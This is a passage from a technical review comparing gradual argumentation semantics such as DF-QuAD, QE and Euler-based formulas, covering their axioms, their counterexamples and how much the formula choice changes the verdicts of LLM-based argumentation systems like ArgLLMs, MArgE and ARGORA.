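Many sets of supporters and attackers can't be paired so that one side is at least as strong in every pair. Munro, Bloch and Lesot (2026), in *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, give an example with a base score of 0.5, supporters at 0.8 and 0.2, and attackers at 0.9 and 0.1. The 0.9 attacker is stronger than either supporter, but the 0.1 attacker is weaker than either. Balance therefore doesn't apply, and the formulas give different results, with 0.47 for DF-QuAD and 0.5 for QE and the Euler-based semantics.

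Balance also allows either verdict when two supporters at 0.5 each face an attacker at 0.8, because one attacker can't be paired with two supporters and neither supporter is as strong as the attacker. DF-QuAD gives False in this case, and QE gives True.

Strict balance would leave the claim at its base score in such cases, but it can't be combined with strict monotonicity. If the attacker's strength rises from 0.8 to 0.81, the two sides still can't be paired off, so strict balance keeps the claim at its base score, whereas strict monotonicity requires the claim's score to fall.

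Reversals can also come from the prior. When a claim starts at 0.8 and faces a single attacker, balance requires its score to fall, but not by any particular amount, so DF-QuAD can take the score below 0.5 while QE leaves it above.

Adding the other principles narrows the range without closing it. Consider this formula, where n is the net support under the sum:

f = w × bⁿ / (w × bⁿ + 1 − w)

For any b above 1 and no greater than 2, it satisfies every principle in the table except strict balance. There are infinitely many such values, and they don't always give the same verdict. If a claim starts at 0.8 and has three attackers of strength 1, it ends at 0.33 with b = 2 and at 0.54 with b = 1.5. (Setting b to e gives the MLP-based semantics, which Potyka introduced in 2021 for treating neural networks as argument graphs. It breaks inertia.)

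The axioms do count against QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. In an example from Amgoud and Ben-Naim, an argument has attackers at 0.8 and 0.9 and one supporter at 0.8, so it should lose strength. Under QuAD, whether it does depends on its starting strength. It loses strength if it starts at 0.7 but rises to 0.422 if it starts at 0.2.

The axioms also exclude formulas that a developer might easily invent. Suppose a system subtracts the attackers' average strength from the supporters' average. If a claim has one supporter at 0.8 and gains another at 0.2, the supporters' average drops to 0.5 and the claim gets weaker. This breaks monotonicity, because an extra supporter should never weaken a claim. Counting the arguments on each side breaks strict monotonicity, because making an argument stronger has no effect.

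A developer could narrow the field further by requiring, say, resilience, which prevents an argument's strength from falling to 0. Whether that is desirable depends on the arguments themselves, so Amgoud and Ben-Naim call resilience optional. The argument "Tweety is a bird, therefore it flies" fails completely once someone points out that Tweety is a penguin, so its final strength should be 0. But if one person recommends a restaurant for its food and another prefers the food elsewhere, the disagreement is no reason to reject the recommendation entirely. A formula uses only the scores and arrows, which can look the same in both cases. Amgoud and Ben-Naim chose to be cautious and ruled out complete defeat in every case.

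They also argue that the right balance between attack and support depends on the task. Treating the two equally makes sense when someone is weighing options. When people reason from conflicting information, an attack may deserve more weight, because refuting one step can defeat the whole argument. They see no reasonable case for giving support more weight than attack, yet their own formula, which lacks duality, does so for a claim that starts at 0.5.

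### A formula designed around counterexamples

Gianvincenzo Alfano and colleagues at the University of Calabria found the results of existing formulas counterintuitive in some small cases. Their paper, *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, proposes new formulas that avoid those results.

Their opening example, a debate about AI and jobs, is meant to show that existing formulas can give opposite answers. A claim starts at 0.5 and has one attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under QE and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics. They miscalculate the result for the MLP-based semantics as 0.62. The formula they print gives 0.35, so all four results fall below 0.5.

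Their main objection to DF-QuAD concerns arguments of strength 1. A claim that starts at 1 and has one attacker of strength 1 falls to 0. If it then gains a second attacker and a supporter, both of strength 1, it returns to 1, although it has more attackers than supporters. The second attacker has no effect, so adding an attacker and a supporter of equal strength completely changes the result.

Alfano and colleagues object that QE's result can fail to reflect how evenly matched the two sides are. Two attackers of strength 1 lower a claim with a base score of 1 to 0.2. Adding 1,000 more attackers and 1,000 supporters, all at strength 1, leaves the net attack at 2 and the claim at 0.2. They argue that the claim should now be close to its base score, because the two sides are almost even. The added arguments would also leave the result unchanged under every other formula that uses the sum.

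These objections conflict. Part of the objection to DF-QuAD is that adding an equal attacker and supporter changes the result, while the objection to QE is that adding them doesn't. Someone could consistently want the result to change gradually, but they would then have to give up cancellation, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim offer as a reasonable principle for decisions.

Alfano and colleagues do give it up. They replace the net support n with a smaller number:

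d = n × |n| / (total strength of supporters + total strength of attackers)

The more evenly matched the sides are, the closer d is to 0. A variant divides by the larger of the two totals instead. They then use d in either of two ways. One puts it into QE's influence function in place of n. The other, the double-ReLU formula, at its standard setting adds half of d to the base score and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

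final strength = w + d/2, kept between 0 and 1

With the modified QE, a claim that starts at 1 and has two attackers of strength 1 still falls to 0.2. Adding another attacker and a supporter, both of strength 1, now raises it to 0.5.

They compared the formulas on 600 synthetic graphs. Each graph had one claim with n supporters and n + 2 attackers, where n was 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000, with 100 graphs for each value. Base scores were random but constrained to keep the net attack at about 2. They measured how far the claim's score moved from its base score. As n grew, the average movement stayed the same under QE, the Euler-based semantics and the MLP-based semantics, but shrank under DF-QuAD and the new formulas. At n = 100, it was close to zero under the modified QE.

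Formulas that use the sum gave flat results because they depend only on the net attack, which the experiment held constant. The simulation therefore illustrates the objection but doesn't show which behaviour is better. It also has little bearing on ArgLLM trees, where no argument has more than one attacker and one supporter.

A setting that multiplies d in the double-ReLU formula was tested on another 100 random graphs, each with 30 to 100 arguments. Lower values kept the arguments' strengths closer to their base scores, as the formula implies.

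The double-ReLU formula also keeps part of a problem that Alfano and colleagues found in DF-QuAD, where one attacker of strength 1 reduces a claim's strength to 0 whatever its base score. Under double-ReLU, the same attacker makes d equal to −1 and lowers the claim's strength by 0.5, so any claim with a base score of 0.5 or less still ends at 0. This violates resilience. Neither resilience nor cancellation is among the twelve principles in their comparison.

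With a single layer and a neutral prior, both new formulas give the same verdict as QE, because d always has the same sign as n.

Their comparison also lists DF-QuAD as failing monotonicity and open-mindedness. DF-QuAD is open-minded by Potyka's definition, and it fails only strict monotonicity, while their comparison defines ordinary monotonicity. A developer who chose a formula by counting the axioms each one satisfies would get different totals from different papers.

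### Matching the formula to the use

Even if no formula is best everywhere, some may suit particular tasks. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) give advice on this in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*. The paper is mainly about obtaining base scores from people, who may find it easier to rank arguments than to score them. A person ranks the arguments and can mark one as "much" preferred to the next, and an algorithm turns the ranking into base scores.

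In the test case, a robot must choose between a slow and a fast pace for feeding a patient who can't eat independently. It considers six arguments, including that the patient is vulnerable and must avoid stress, and that slow eating leaves less time with a visiting niece. Both options start with a strength of 0.5, and the robot picks the one with the higher final strength.

Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of rankings and settings and recorded the robot's choice under three formulas. Cohen's kappa, given in brackets, measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1.

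| Formulas compared | Base scores centred on 0.5 | Base scores not centred |
|---|---|---|
| QE and Euler-based | 98% (0.96) | 96% (0.92) |
| QE and DF-QuAD | 85% (0.65) | 81% (0.52) |
| Euler-based and DF-QuAD | 84% (0.62) | 81% (0.52) |

Switching from QE to DF-QuAD changed the robot's choice in 15% to 19% of cases. All the samples used the same six arguments and the same arrows between them, so the rate could be quite different on another graph. The rankings were also random, which real people's rankings are unlikely to be.

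Civit and colleagues base their advice on how much one attacker or supporter of full strength changes an argument's strength. It moves the strength all the way to 0 or 1 under DF-QuAD, halfway there under QE, and hardly at all under the Euler-based semantics if the argument starts near 0 or 1. They conclude that DF-QuAD can suit safety-critical settings, where the most important arguments should be decisive, but may be less robust when preferences are noisy. They recommend QE as a compromise for explainable decision support, and the Euler-based semantics where some arguments are non-negotiable or priorities are rigid.

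The advice on safety follows only if the safety arguments are the strongest ones and are all on the same side. DF-QuAD makes any argument of strength 1 decisive, including one in favour of the dangerous option. When an option faces several serious objections, DF-QuAD can also be less cautious than QE and the Euler-based semantics. Suppose an option at 0.5 has three safety objections and one supporting argument, all of strength 1. DF-QuAD leaves the option at 0.5, because the second and third objections add nothing to the first. QE lowers it to 0.10 and the Euler-based semantics to 0.30.

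Civit and colleagues didn't test noise, but the formulas partly support their warning. A small change in a single attacker's strength changes the claim's final strength by at most about 0.65 times the base score per unit of change under QE, and by the full base score under DF-QuAD. But a steadier score doesn't always mean a steadier decision. In the smallest tree with a neutral prior, noise reverses the verdict at the same point under every formula. And when a side has several strong arguments, saturation makes DF-QuAD less sensitive than QE.

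The advice on rigid priorities is mistaken because an argument can stay strong under attack without deciding the outcome. The Euler-based semantics keeps an argument's strength near 1 when others attack it, but it also limits how much that argument can affect an option. Options start at 0.5, and an attacker of strength 1 lowers an option only to 0.37, compared with 0.25 under QE and 0 under DF-QuAD. If the option also has three minor supporters at 0.4, it ends at 0.53 under the Euler-based semantics, above its starting point, so the minor arguments outweigh the non-negotiable one. Under DF-QuAD, the same option ends at 0.39.

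It is also unknown whether users would prefer the decisions this advice leads to. Civit and colleagues plan a user study but have not yet reported one.

### How people weigh arguments

One could also choose the formula that best matches human judgement. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic tested whether people follow four principles. Anonymity requires that an argument's strength not depend on its name, and independence requires that it not depend on arguments unconnected to it. Under void precedence, an argument with no attackers is stronger than one with attackers. Under maximality, an argument with no attackers keeps its base score.

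Vesic and colleagues randomly assigned 96 participants to two groups. One group read the arguments as text only, and the other also saw them drawn as a graph. People who saw the graph followed the principles more often.

DF-QuAD, QE and the Euler-based semantics all satisfy these four principles when the arguments start from the same base score, so the experiment could not have favoured one over the others. The principles matched people's judgements better when they had a diagram.

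Teovanović, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, report this study and a second one that added new principles, including simple reinstatement (an argument recovers when something else attacks its attacker). The second study partly replicated the earlier findings, but the benefit of seeing a graph didn't extend to the new principles. Teovanović and colleagues also found that people who worked without a diagram did better if they drew one themselves, and that a short tutorial on argumentation theory significantly improved performance on several principles.

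The tutorial may have helped people recognise the principles as correct, which would support using them as standards, or it may only have taught them what answers the researchers wanted. In either case, untrained judgement doesn't match the principles closely enough to serve as an independent argument for them.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus cite empirical support for including support links as well as attacks. This evidence justifies using a QBAF, but not any particular formula for it. Cramer and Guillaume gave participants twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, with both text and a diagram of the attacks, and compared their answers with several semantics that accept or reject arguments outright. Grounded and CF2 semantics predicted the answers best, and some participants seemed to use a simpler strategy that grounded semantics matched very well. These semantics don't combine numerical scores,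 so the results don't carry over to DF-QuAD or QE.

An experiment to decide between the gradual formulas would need cases where they disagree. For instance, participants could see two moderately good reasons for a claim and one strong reason against it, rate each reason separately, and then judge the claim. If most people sided with the two moderate reasons, that would favour the sum over the product. Researchers would also need to vary how much the reasons overlap, because people might discount a second reason that repeats the first, which none of the three formulas can do.

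## Experiments that change only the formula

Three research groups have run a language-model system under more than one gradual semantics. Accuracy changed little in most of their tests, and never by more than six percentage points. No formula was the most accurate in all three studies. In two of them, the system beat a simpler method on some tests only under some formulas. Two formulas can also be equally accurate and still disagree about many claims, so comparing accuracy alone misses much of the formula's effect.

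A clean comparison applies each formula to the same saved argument trees, so that nothing else changes.

### Trees with one argument on each side

Freedman and colleagues compared DF-QuAD with QE in a supplement to their paper on ArgLLMs. They used three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false, and made the claims by rewriting questions from existing tests as statements. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The seven main models were Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini. They tested an eighth model only on MedClaim. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and current models are far stronger.

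Freedman and colleagues write that QE's results closely matched DF-QuAD's but were slightly worse. The results did match closely, but QE was not worse overall. The supplement covers 22 combinations of model and claim set, each in four variants:

| Variant | QE more accurate | DF-QuAD more accurate | Equal | Average lead of QE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prior, depth 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
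| Neutral prior, depth 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Estimated prior, depth 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.0 |
| Estimated prior, depth 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 0.5 |

QE also has the larger individual leads, while DF-QuAD never leads by more than two points. With Mistral on MedClaim, at depth 2 with an estimated prior, QE scores 0.57 and DF-QuAD 0.52. On StrategyClaim, QE leads by four points with GPT-3.5-turbo in the same variant and with Llama 3 at depth 2 with a neutral prior. The remark that QE was slightly worse does fit the results on TruthfulClaim with an estimated prior, where DF-QuAD is ahead in seven comparisons and QE in four.

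Every common formula gives the same verdict on a depth-1 tree with a neutral prior, so the two formulas had to tie there. The 22 ties suggest that Freedman and colleagues applied both formulas to the same saved trees. Their models produced different text on each run, so new trees would almost certainly have changed some of the 22 accuracies.

Three of the DF-QuAD accuracies that the supplement repeats from the main paper differ by one point: GPT-3.5-turbo on TruthfulClaim and on StrategyClaim at depth 1 with an estimated prior, and Gemma 2 on StrategyClaim at depth 2 with a neutral prior. The discrepancy is larger for the eighth model, which the main paper lists as GPT-4o, with DF-QuAD accuracies between 0.74 and 0.83, and the supplement lists as GPT-4, with accuracies between 0.52 and 0.64. Either these are two different models or one of the rows is wrong. In the supplement, QE gains two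 points with this model in one variant and loses two in another, so leaving the model out does not change the overall result.

### Why QE stays closer to the model's first opinion

On ArgLLM trees, DF-QuAD and QE can differ only in their influence functions. With an estimated prior, QE always needs a larger net attack than DF-QuAD to move a claim from above 0.5 to below it, and a larger net support to move one from below 0.5 to above it. So whenever the two disagree at depth 1, DF-QuAD has moved the claim across 0.5 from the model's initial estimate and QE has left it on the same side.

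At depth 1, DF-QuAD and QE each came out ahead in eight comparisons. This tie therefore suggests that when the arguments reversed the model's own judgment under DF-QuAD but not under QE, the reversals were right about as often as they were wrong.

The accuracies fit this account. The natural comparison is Freedman and colleagues' confidence-only baseline, which uses no arguments. For the seven main models, there are 42 comparisons with an estimated prior. QE's accuracy is closer to this baseline in 22 of them and DF-QuAD's in three, and in the other 17 they are equally close. Four examples at depth 2 show what follows:

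| Model and claims | Confidence only | DF-QuAD | QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MedClaim | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, MedClaim | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, StrategyClaim | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mistral, TruthfulClaim | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

QE reduced the loss in accuracy where the arguments made a model less accurate, as they did for Mistral on MedClaim, but it also reduced the gain where they helped, as on TruthfulClaim. Which formula scores higher may therefore depend mostly on whether a model's arguments improve on its guesses. That could change with every new model, so these results are a weak reason to prefer either formula.

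Most of QE's overall lead comes from MedClaim, where the smaller models did little better than chance. Mistral's accuracy on MedClaim ranges from 0.50 to 0.57 across both formulas and all four variants. A five-point gain so close to chance is not evidence that QE weighs medical arguments well.

### Trees with many arguments on each side

DF-QuAD combines arguments with a product and QE with a sum. Testing whether this difference matters requires several arguments on the same side, which ArgLLM trees lack. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds suitable trees with three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini). Each model writes up to three arguments about the claim and chooses how many of them support it. At depth 2, it writes up to three more about each of those. MArgE then merges the three trees into one, so the claim can have as many as nine arguments directly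 beneath it.

GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, scores the arguments. It picks one of seven labels, from "uncertain" to "certain", and MArgE converts the label into a base score between 0.05 and 0.95. The prior is either 0.5 or GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim on a similar five-label scale.

Ng and colleagues compared DF-QuAD with QE on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim, with 500 claims each, but only for the version of MArgE that combines arguments with nearly the same meaning.

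| Claims | Depth | Prior | DF-QuAD | QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 1 | Neutral | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| TruthfulClaim | 2 | Neutral | 0.690 | 0.676 |
| TruthfulClaim | 1 | Estimated | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| TruthfulClaim | 2 | Estimated | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| StrategyClaim | 1 | Neutral | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| StrategyClaim | 2 | Neutral | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| StrategyClaim | 1 | Estimated | 0.796 | 0.768 |
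| StrategyClaim | 2 | Estimated | 0.824 | 0.766 |

DF-QuAD is ahead in six of the eight settings. Ng and colleagues say this is consistent with the earlier findings on ArgLLMs. The result matches Freedman and colleagues' remark about QE, but not their figures.

The gaps between the formulas are zero to seven claims out of 500 with a neutral prior and 14 to 29 with an estimated prior. Ng and colleagues also repeated the whole MArgE process under DF-QuAD. Over three runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.9 points in the four settings with an estimated prior. The gaps with an estimated prior are about two to five times the typical difference between two runs, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

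The gaps are large enough to reverse one of the paper's main conclusions. Ng and colleagues report that MArgE beats GPT-4o mini working alone on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. GPT-4o mini scores 0.802 and 0.794 when it reasons step by step without arguments from the other models. In the table above, MArgE with an estimated prior exceeds both scores under DF-QuAD, though only by one claim on StrategyClaim at depth 1. Under QE it falls below both, so a reader who saw only those results would conclude that the three small models made GPT-4o mini worse.

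The most likely explanation is saturation. When both sides have several good arguments, the two sides nearly cancel under DF-QuAD and the claim stays close to its prior, whereas under QE the side with more arguments can overturn the claim. Suppose GPT-4o mini rates a claim "probably true", which MArgE converts to 0.75. The claim has five attackers and three supporters, all rated "quite certain", or 0.65. DF-QuAD gives a net attack of 0.04 and a final strength of 0.72, so the verdict is True. QE gives a net attack of 1.3 and a final strength of 0.28, so the verdict is False.

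The number of arguments on each side also carries information, because the prompts for Llama and Phi tell the model to decide first whether the claim is probably true and then to write mostly arguments for that view. A majority of attackers can therefore amount to a majority vote against the claim by models weaker than the one rating it. QE gives this vote more weight than DF-QuAD, where it has little effect once both sides are strong.

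QE stays closer to the prior when there is one argument on each side, while DF-QuAD stays closer when there are many strong arguments on both sides. In MArgE, the prior came from the best model involved, so the formula that stayed closer to it had an advantage.

The size of the effect remains somewhat uncertain because Ng and colleagues do not specify whether they applied QE to the same trees or generated new ones. The results here offer no check like the 22 ties, because the formulas can disagree even at depth 1 with a neutral prior when a side has several arguments. If they generated new trees, part of each gap comes from the models' random variation.

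### Five formulas on the same graphs

Jin and colleagues made the widest comparison with ARGORA, their multi-expert system. They evaluated the same arguments and graphs under all five common formulas.

ARGORA picks one answer from several and does not judge a single claim. One copy of a language model acts as an orchestrator, which assigns areas of expertise to several other copies. Each expert proposes an answer independently, and each distinct proposal becomes the root of its own tree. The discussion then adds up to three layers:

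- Every expert agrees or disagrees with the proposed answer and gives reasons, which become supporters or attackers of the root.
- Experts who did not write a given reason review it, which adds supporters and attackers beneath it.
- The author of a reason may reply to each attack on it, and the reply attacks the attack.

The orchestrator rates every argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and averages the three ratings to get the base score. Its instructions discourage extreme and inflated ratings. The formula computes the final strength of each root, and the strongest answer wins. A separate judging step can later replace the winner, but the comparison of formulas below uses the results before that step.

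Because the answers compete, there is no threshold of 0.5, and the guarantee for the smallest tree doesn't apply. Suppose one answer starts at 0.70 and has one objection of strength 0.4, while a rival starts at 0.55 and has no arguments beneath it. DF-QuAD lowers the first answer to 0.42, so the rival wins. QE lowers it only to 0.60, so the first answer wins. SD-DF-QuAD gives the same winner as DF-QuAD, and both Euler formulas give the same winner as QE.

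Jin and colleagues first tested seven multiple-choice benchmarks with GPT-4o mini and three experts. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, MedQA covers medicine, TruthfulQA covers misconceptions, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The other three come from MuSR, a collection of long stories in which the reader must solve a murder, work out where someone would look for an object, or assign people to teams. They then repeated the tests on the five hardest benchmarks with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, and five experts.

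Their benchmark tables give the results for DF-QuAD, which is ARGORA's default, and for whichever formula scored highest on that benchmark. DF-QuAD itself scored highest on four of the twelve: MedQA, the murder mysteries and team allocation with GPT-4o mini, and object placement with GPT-5-mini. The other eight were:

| Model and benchmark | DF-QuAD | Best formula | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
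| GPT-4o mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.638 | Euler-based, 0.640 | 1 of 500 |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulQA | 0.882 | SD-DF-QuAD, 0.886 | 2 of 500 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPQA Diamond | 0.450 | QE, 0.480 | 6 of 198 |
| GPT-4o mini, object placement | 0.523 | EBT, 0.532 | 2 of 256 |
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.798 | SD-DF-QuAD, 0.806 | 4 of 500 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 0.768 | QE, 0.778 | 2 of 198 |
| GPT-5-mini, murder mysteries | 0.712 | EBT, 0.724 | 3 of 250 |
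| GPT-5-mini, team allocation | 0.780 | SD-DF-QuAD, 0.780 | 0 of 250 |

The differences are small, and each of the five formulas is the best in at least one case. The two models share a best formula on only one of the five benchmarks that both were tested on, GPQA Diamond, so a developer could not have used one model's results to predict the best formula for the other. From one model to the other, the best formula changes from DF-QuAD to EBT on the murder mysteries and from EBT to DF-QuAD on object placement. Jin and colleagues suggest that future systems could adapt the formula to the task, but a pattern that changes with the model would be hard to learn and might only be noise.

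The tables compare DF-QuAD with the best formula and omit the worst, so they understate the range of outcomes. On MedQA, for example, they show that no formula beat DF-QuAD's 0.812, but not how much lower the others scored.

The formulas also put strengths on different scales. Jin and colleagues measured the margin by which the strongest correct answer beat the strongest wrong one. On TruthfulQA with GPT-4o mini, the average margin was 0.269 under DF-QuAD and 0.172 under SD-DF-QuAD, although SD-DF-QuAD was slightly more accurate. A wider margin under one formula than under another therefore doesn't mean the answer is more trustworthy.

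### Picking the best formula with the answer key

On GPQA Diamond with GPT-4o mini, switching from DF-QuAD to QE raises accuracy from 45.0% to 48.0%. It also lowers a p-value from 0.416 to 0.039, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The p-value concerns the effect of argumentation, not the difference between formulas. Jin and colleagues compared the answer with the highest base score, which would win without discussion, with the answer that wins after the formula has counted all the arguments. Under DF-QuAD, argumentation corrected 12 wrong winners and spoiled 10 right ones. If it were equally likely to correct or spoil a winner, at least 12 of these 22 changes would be corrections 41.6% of the time. Under QE, it corrected 15 and spoiled 6, and chance alone would produce at least 15 corrections only 3.9% of the time.

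On this benchmark, the choice of formula appears to decide whether argumentation helps, but Jin and colleagues found the best formula by checking all five against the correct answers. They acknowledge this and describe the result as an upper bound that no deployed system could reach, because a system in use has no answer key.

Selecting the most accurate formula distorts the p-value as well as the accuracy. The number of right answers before argumentation is the same for every formula, so the most accurate formula also has the largest surplus of corrected answers over spoiled ones, which is what the test measures. Choosing the most accurate of five formulas and then testing it is close to running five tests and reporting the most favourable result.

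If argumentation had no effect and the five tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The formulas are applied to the same graphs, so the true rate is lower, though still above 5% unless the tests all agree. A strict correction multiplies each selected p-value by five. This raises the p-value for GPQA Diamond from 0.039 to 0.195. On MMLU-Pro, where DF-QuAD gave 0.074, it raises the p-value for the Euler-based semantics from 0.026 to 0.13, so neither result remains significant.

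Two results hold under the default formula, DF-QuAD, so they do not depend on the selection. The p-value is 0.032 for GPT-4o mini on MedQA and 0.001 for GPT-5-mini on team allocation, where argumentation corrected 17 answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. These results are some evidence that ARGORA's discussions help, but there is little evidence that one formula helps more than another.

The selection also affects the comparison with simpler methods. On GPQA Diamond, a majority vote among three separate attempts scores 45.9%. Jin and colleagues cite a gain to 48.0%, which ARGORA achieves with QE. With DF-QuAD, ARGORA scores 45.0%, below the majority vote.

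### What accuracy leaves out

All three studies measure how often each formula is right. Measuring how much the outcome depends on the formula requires the share of claims on which two formulas give different verdicts.

For true-or-false claims, the two are connected by simple arithmetic. Let b be the number of claims that only DF-QuAD gets right, and c the number that only QE gets right. Then:

difference in number of correct verdicts = c − b

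number of verdict reversals = b + c

Since neither b nor c can be negative, the number of reversals is at least the difference in correct verdicts. Mistral's five-point gap on MedClaim is 25 of 500 claims, so changing the formula reversed at least 25 verdicts (or 21, allowing for rounding in the published accuracies). The gap would be the same if only QE were right on 125 claims and only DF-QuAD on 100, but there would then be 225 reversals.

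The number of reversals also cannot exceed the two formulas' combined errors, because when they disagree about a true-or-false claim, exactly one of them is wrong. Mistral made 240 errors under DF-QuAD and 215 under QE, so its accuracies are consistent with anywhere from 25 to 455 reversals.

Equal accuracy doesn't show how many decisions are reversed either. GPT-4o mini scores 0.71 on MedClaim with an estimated prior under either formula, at both depths. That could mean no reversals or as many as 290, half of them improvements and half new mistakes. The formulas are also equally accurate at depth 1 with a neutral prior, but there the number of reversals must be zero, which follows from the mathematics of the formulas and can't be inferred from the accuracies.

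ARGORA's counts of corrected and spoiled answers allow a tighter estimate. On MMLU-Pro with GPT-5-mini, argumentation corrected 18 answers and spoiled 16 under DF-QuAD, and corrected 11 and spoiled 4 under SD-DF-QuAD. Both formulas started from the same winners. At least 7 of the answers that DF-QuAD corrected must have stayed wrong under SD-DF-QuAD, and at least 12 of those it spoiled must have stayed right. The two formulas therefore chose different answers to at least 19 questions, although their accuracies differ by only 4. (These bounds are approximate, because in most of the eight comparisons the published counts and accuracies disagree by one to three questions.)

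The table gives the possible range for the cases with the largest gaps in ArgLLMs and MArgE, and for two ARGORA cases. The upper limit for ARGORA is the number of questions on which the experts proposed different answers, because no formula can change a unanimous result.

| Case | Formulas | Fewest changed verdicts | Most changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM: Mistral, MedClaim, depth 2, estimated prior | DF-QuAD and QE | 25 of 500 (5%) | 455 (91%) |
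| MArgE: StrategyClaim, depth 2, estimated prior | DF-QuAD and QE | 29 of 500 (6%) | 205 (41%) |
| MArgE: TruthfulClaim, either depth, estimated prior | DF-QuAD and QE | 28 of 500 (6%) | 208 (42%) |
| ARGORA: GPT-4o mini, GPQA Diamond | DF-QuAD and QE | 7 of 198 (4%) | 106 (54%) |
| ARGORA: GPT-5-mini, MMLU-Pro | DF-QuAD and SD-DF-QuAD | 19 of 500 (4%) | 169 (34%) |

The upper limits are far too high as estimates of how often the two formulas disagree. Both formulas use the same scores and move claims in the same direction whenever one side is clearly stronger, so they should disagree much less often than these limits allow. The lower limits are too low because they count only the reversals that don't cancel out. When about half the reversals are right, the right and wrong ones cancel almost completely, which is roughly what happened in the ArgLLM trees at depth 1 with an estimated prior.

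The same gap in the evidence affects any direct test of QE against DF-QuAD. On GPQA Diamond with GPT-4o mini, ARGORA's counts imply that QE was right and DF-QuAD wrong on at least 7 more questions than the reverse. If the two differed in correctness on only those 7 questions, a standard two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.016. But the counts are also consistent with 25 such questions in QE's favour and 18 in DF-QuAD's, which would give a p-value of about 0.36. Neither p-value is corrected for having picked QE as the best of five.

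None of the three comparisons includes a reversal rate. The nearest figure is still the 15% to 19% from Civit and colleagues' feeding robot, but that doesn't estimate the rate for arguments that a language model has written and scored. Anyone with saved argument trees could measure this rate by computing each verdict with two formulas and counting how many verdicts differ, without an answer key or further calls to a model.

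## How the formula compares with other design choices

Changing the formula usually affects accuracy less than changing the prior, the source of the arguments or the method of scoring them. Freedman and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they varied both the prior and the formula on the same models and claims. Across their seven main models, switching between a neutral and an estimated prior under DF-QuAD changed accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points, up or down. Switching between DF-QuAD and QE changed it by 0.6 points, or 0.8 if we exclude the variant in which the two formulas always lead to the same decision.

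### The prior

The estimated prior gave higher accuracy in 35 of 42 comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same accuracy in three. The size of the gain varied a great deal, as these depth-1 results show:

| Model and claims | Neutral prior | Estimated prior | Confidence only, no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TruthfulClaim | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, StrategyClaim | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
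| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 7B, TruthfulClaim | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The last column explains most of the gain. At either depth, ArgLLMs with an estimated prior score on average within 0.3 points of asking the model directly how confident it is. With a neutral prior, they score four to five points worse. So the estimated prior mainly restores the model's own confidence estimate, which a neutral prior discards. Changing the formula couldn't restore it, because a formula only combines the numbers it receives.

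The choice of model that supplies the prior also matters. Han and colleagues tested this by predicting the outcomes of real debates from transcripts with the results removed. Their 2,186 true-or-false cases come from six collections and include whether a reply changed an online poster's mind, which side won a formal debate, whether the petitioner won at the Supreme Court, and what Wikipedia editors decided about a page proposed for deletion.

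Their method, Qnt-Arg, uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write and score the arguments. The prior comes from Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns scores for given answers and doesn't write text. The formula is DF-QuAD with weighted links, so each argument's strength is multiplied by the weight of its link before the product combines it with others. An argument of strength 0.9 with a link weight of 0.2 counts as only 0.18. Han and colleagues then changed parts of the method and left the formula alone:

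| Version of Qnt-Arg at depth 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 78.41% |
| One score for each argument and its link together | 76.72% |
| Prior from DeepSeek | 75.30% |
| Neutral prior | 74.75% |
| Neutral prior, and one score for each argument and its link | 72.37% |

The arguments and scores stayed the same when the prior changed, so they can't explain the differences between priors. DeepSeek's prior improves on a neutral one by only 0.55 points, while Decider's improves on it by 3.66. Decider is better at these predictions and reaches 76.99% without any arguments. The arguments and the formula add another 1.42 points, or 31 cases.

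### The source of the arguments

Han and colleagues also ran ArgLLM on the debates. It scored 65.69% at depth 1 and 64.64% at depth 2, well below the 74.38% that DeepSeek scored when asked directly. They used a neutral prior, which Freedman and colleagues had found to be the weaker setting. An estimated prior might therefore have closed part of the gap, but a different formula could not have helped at depth 1.

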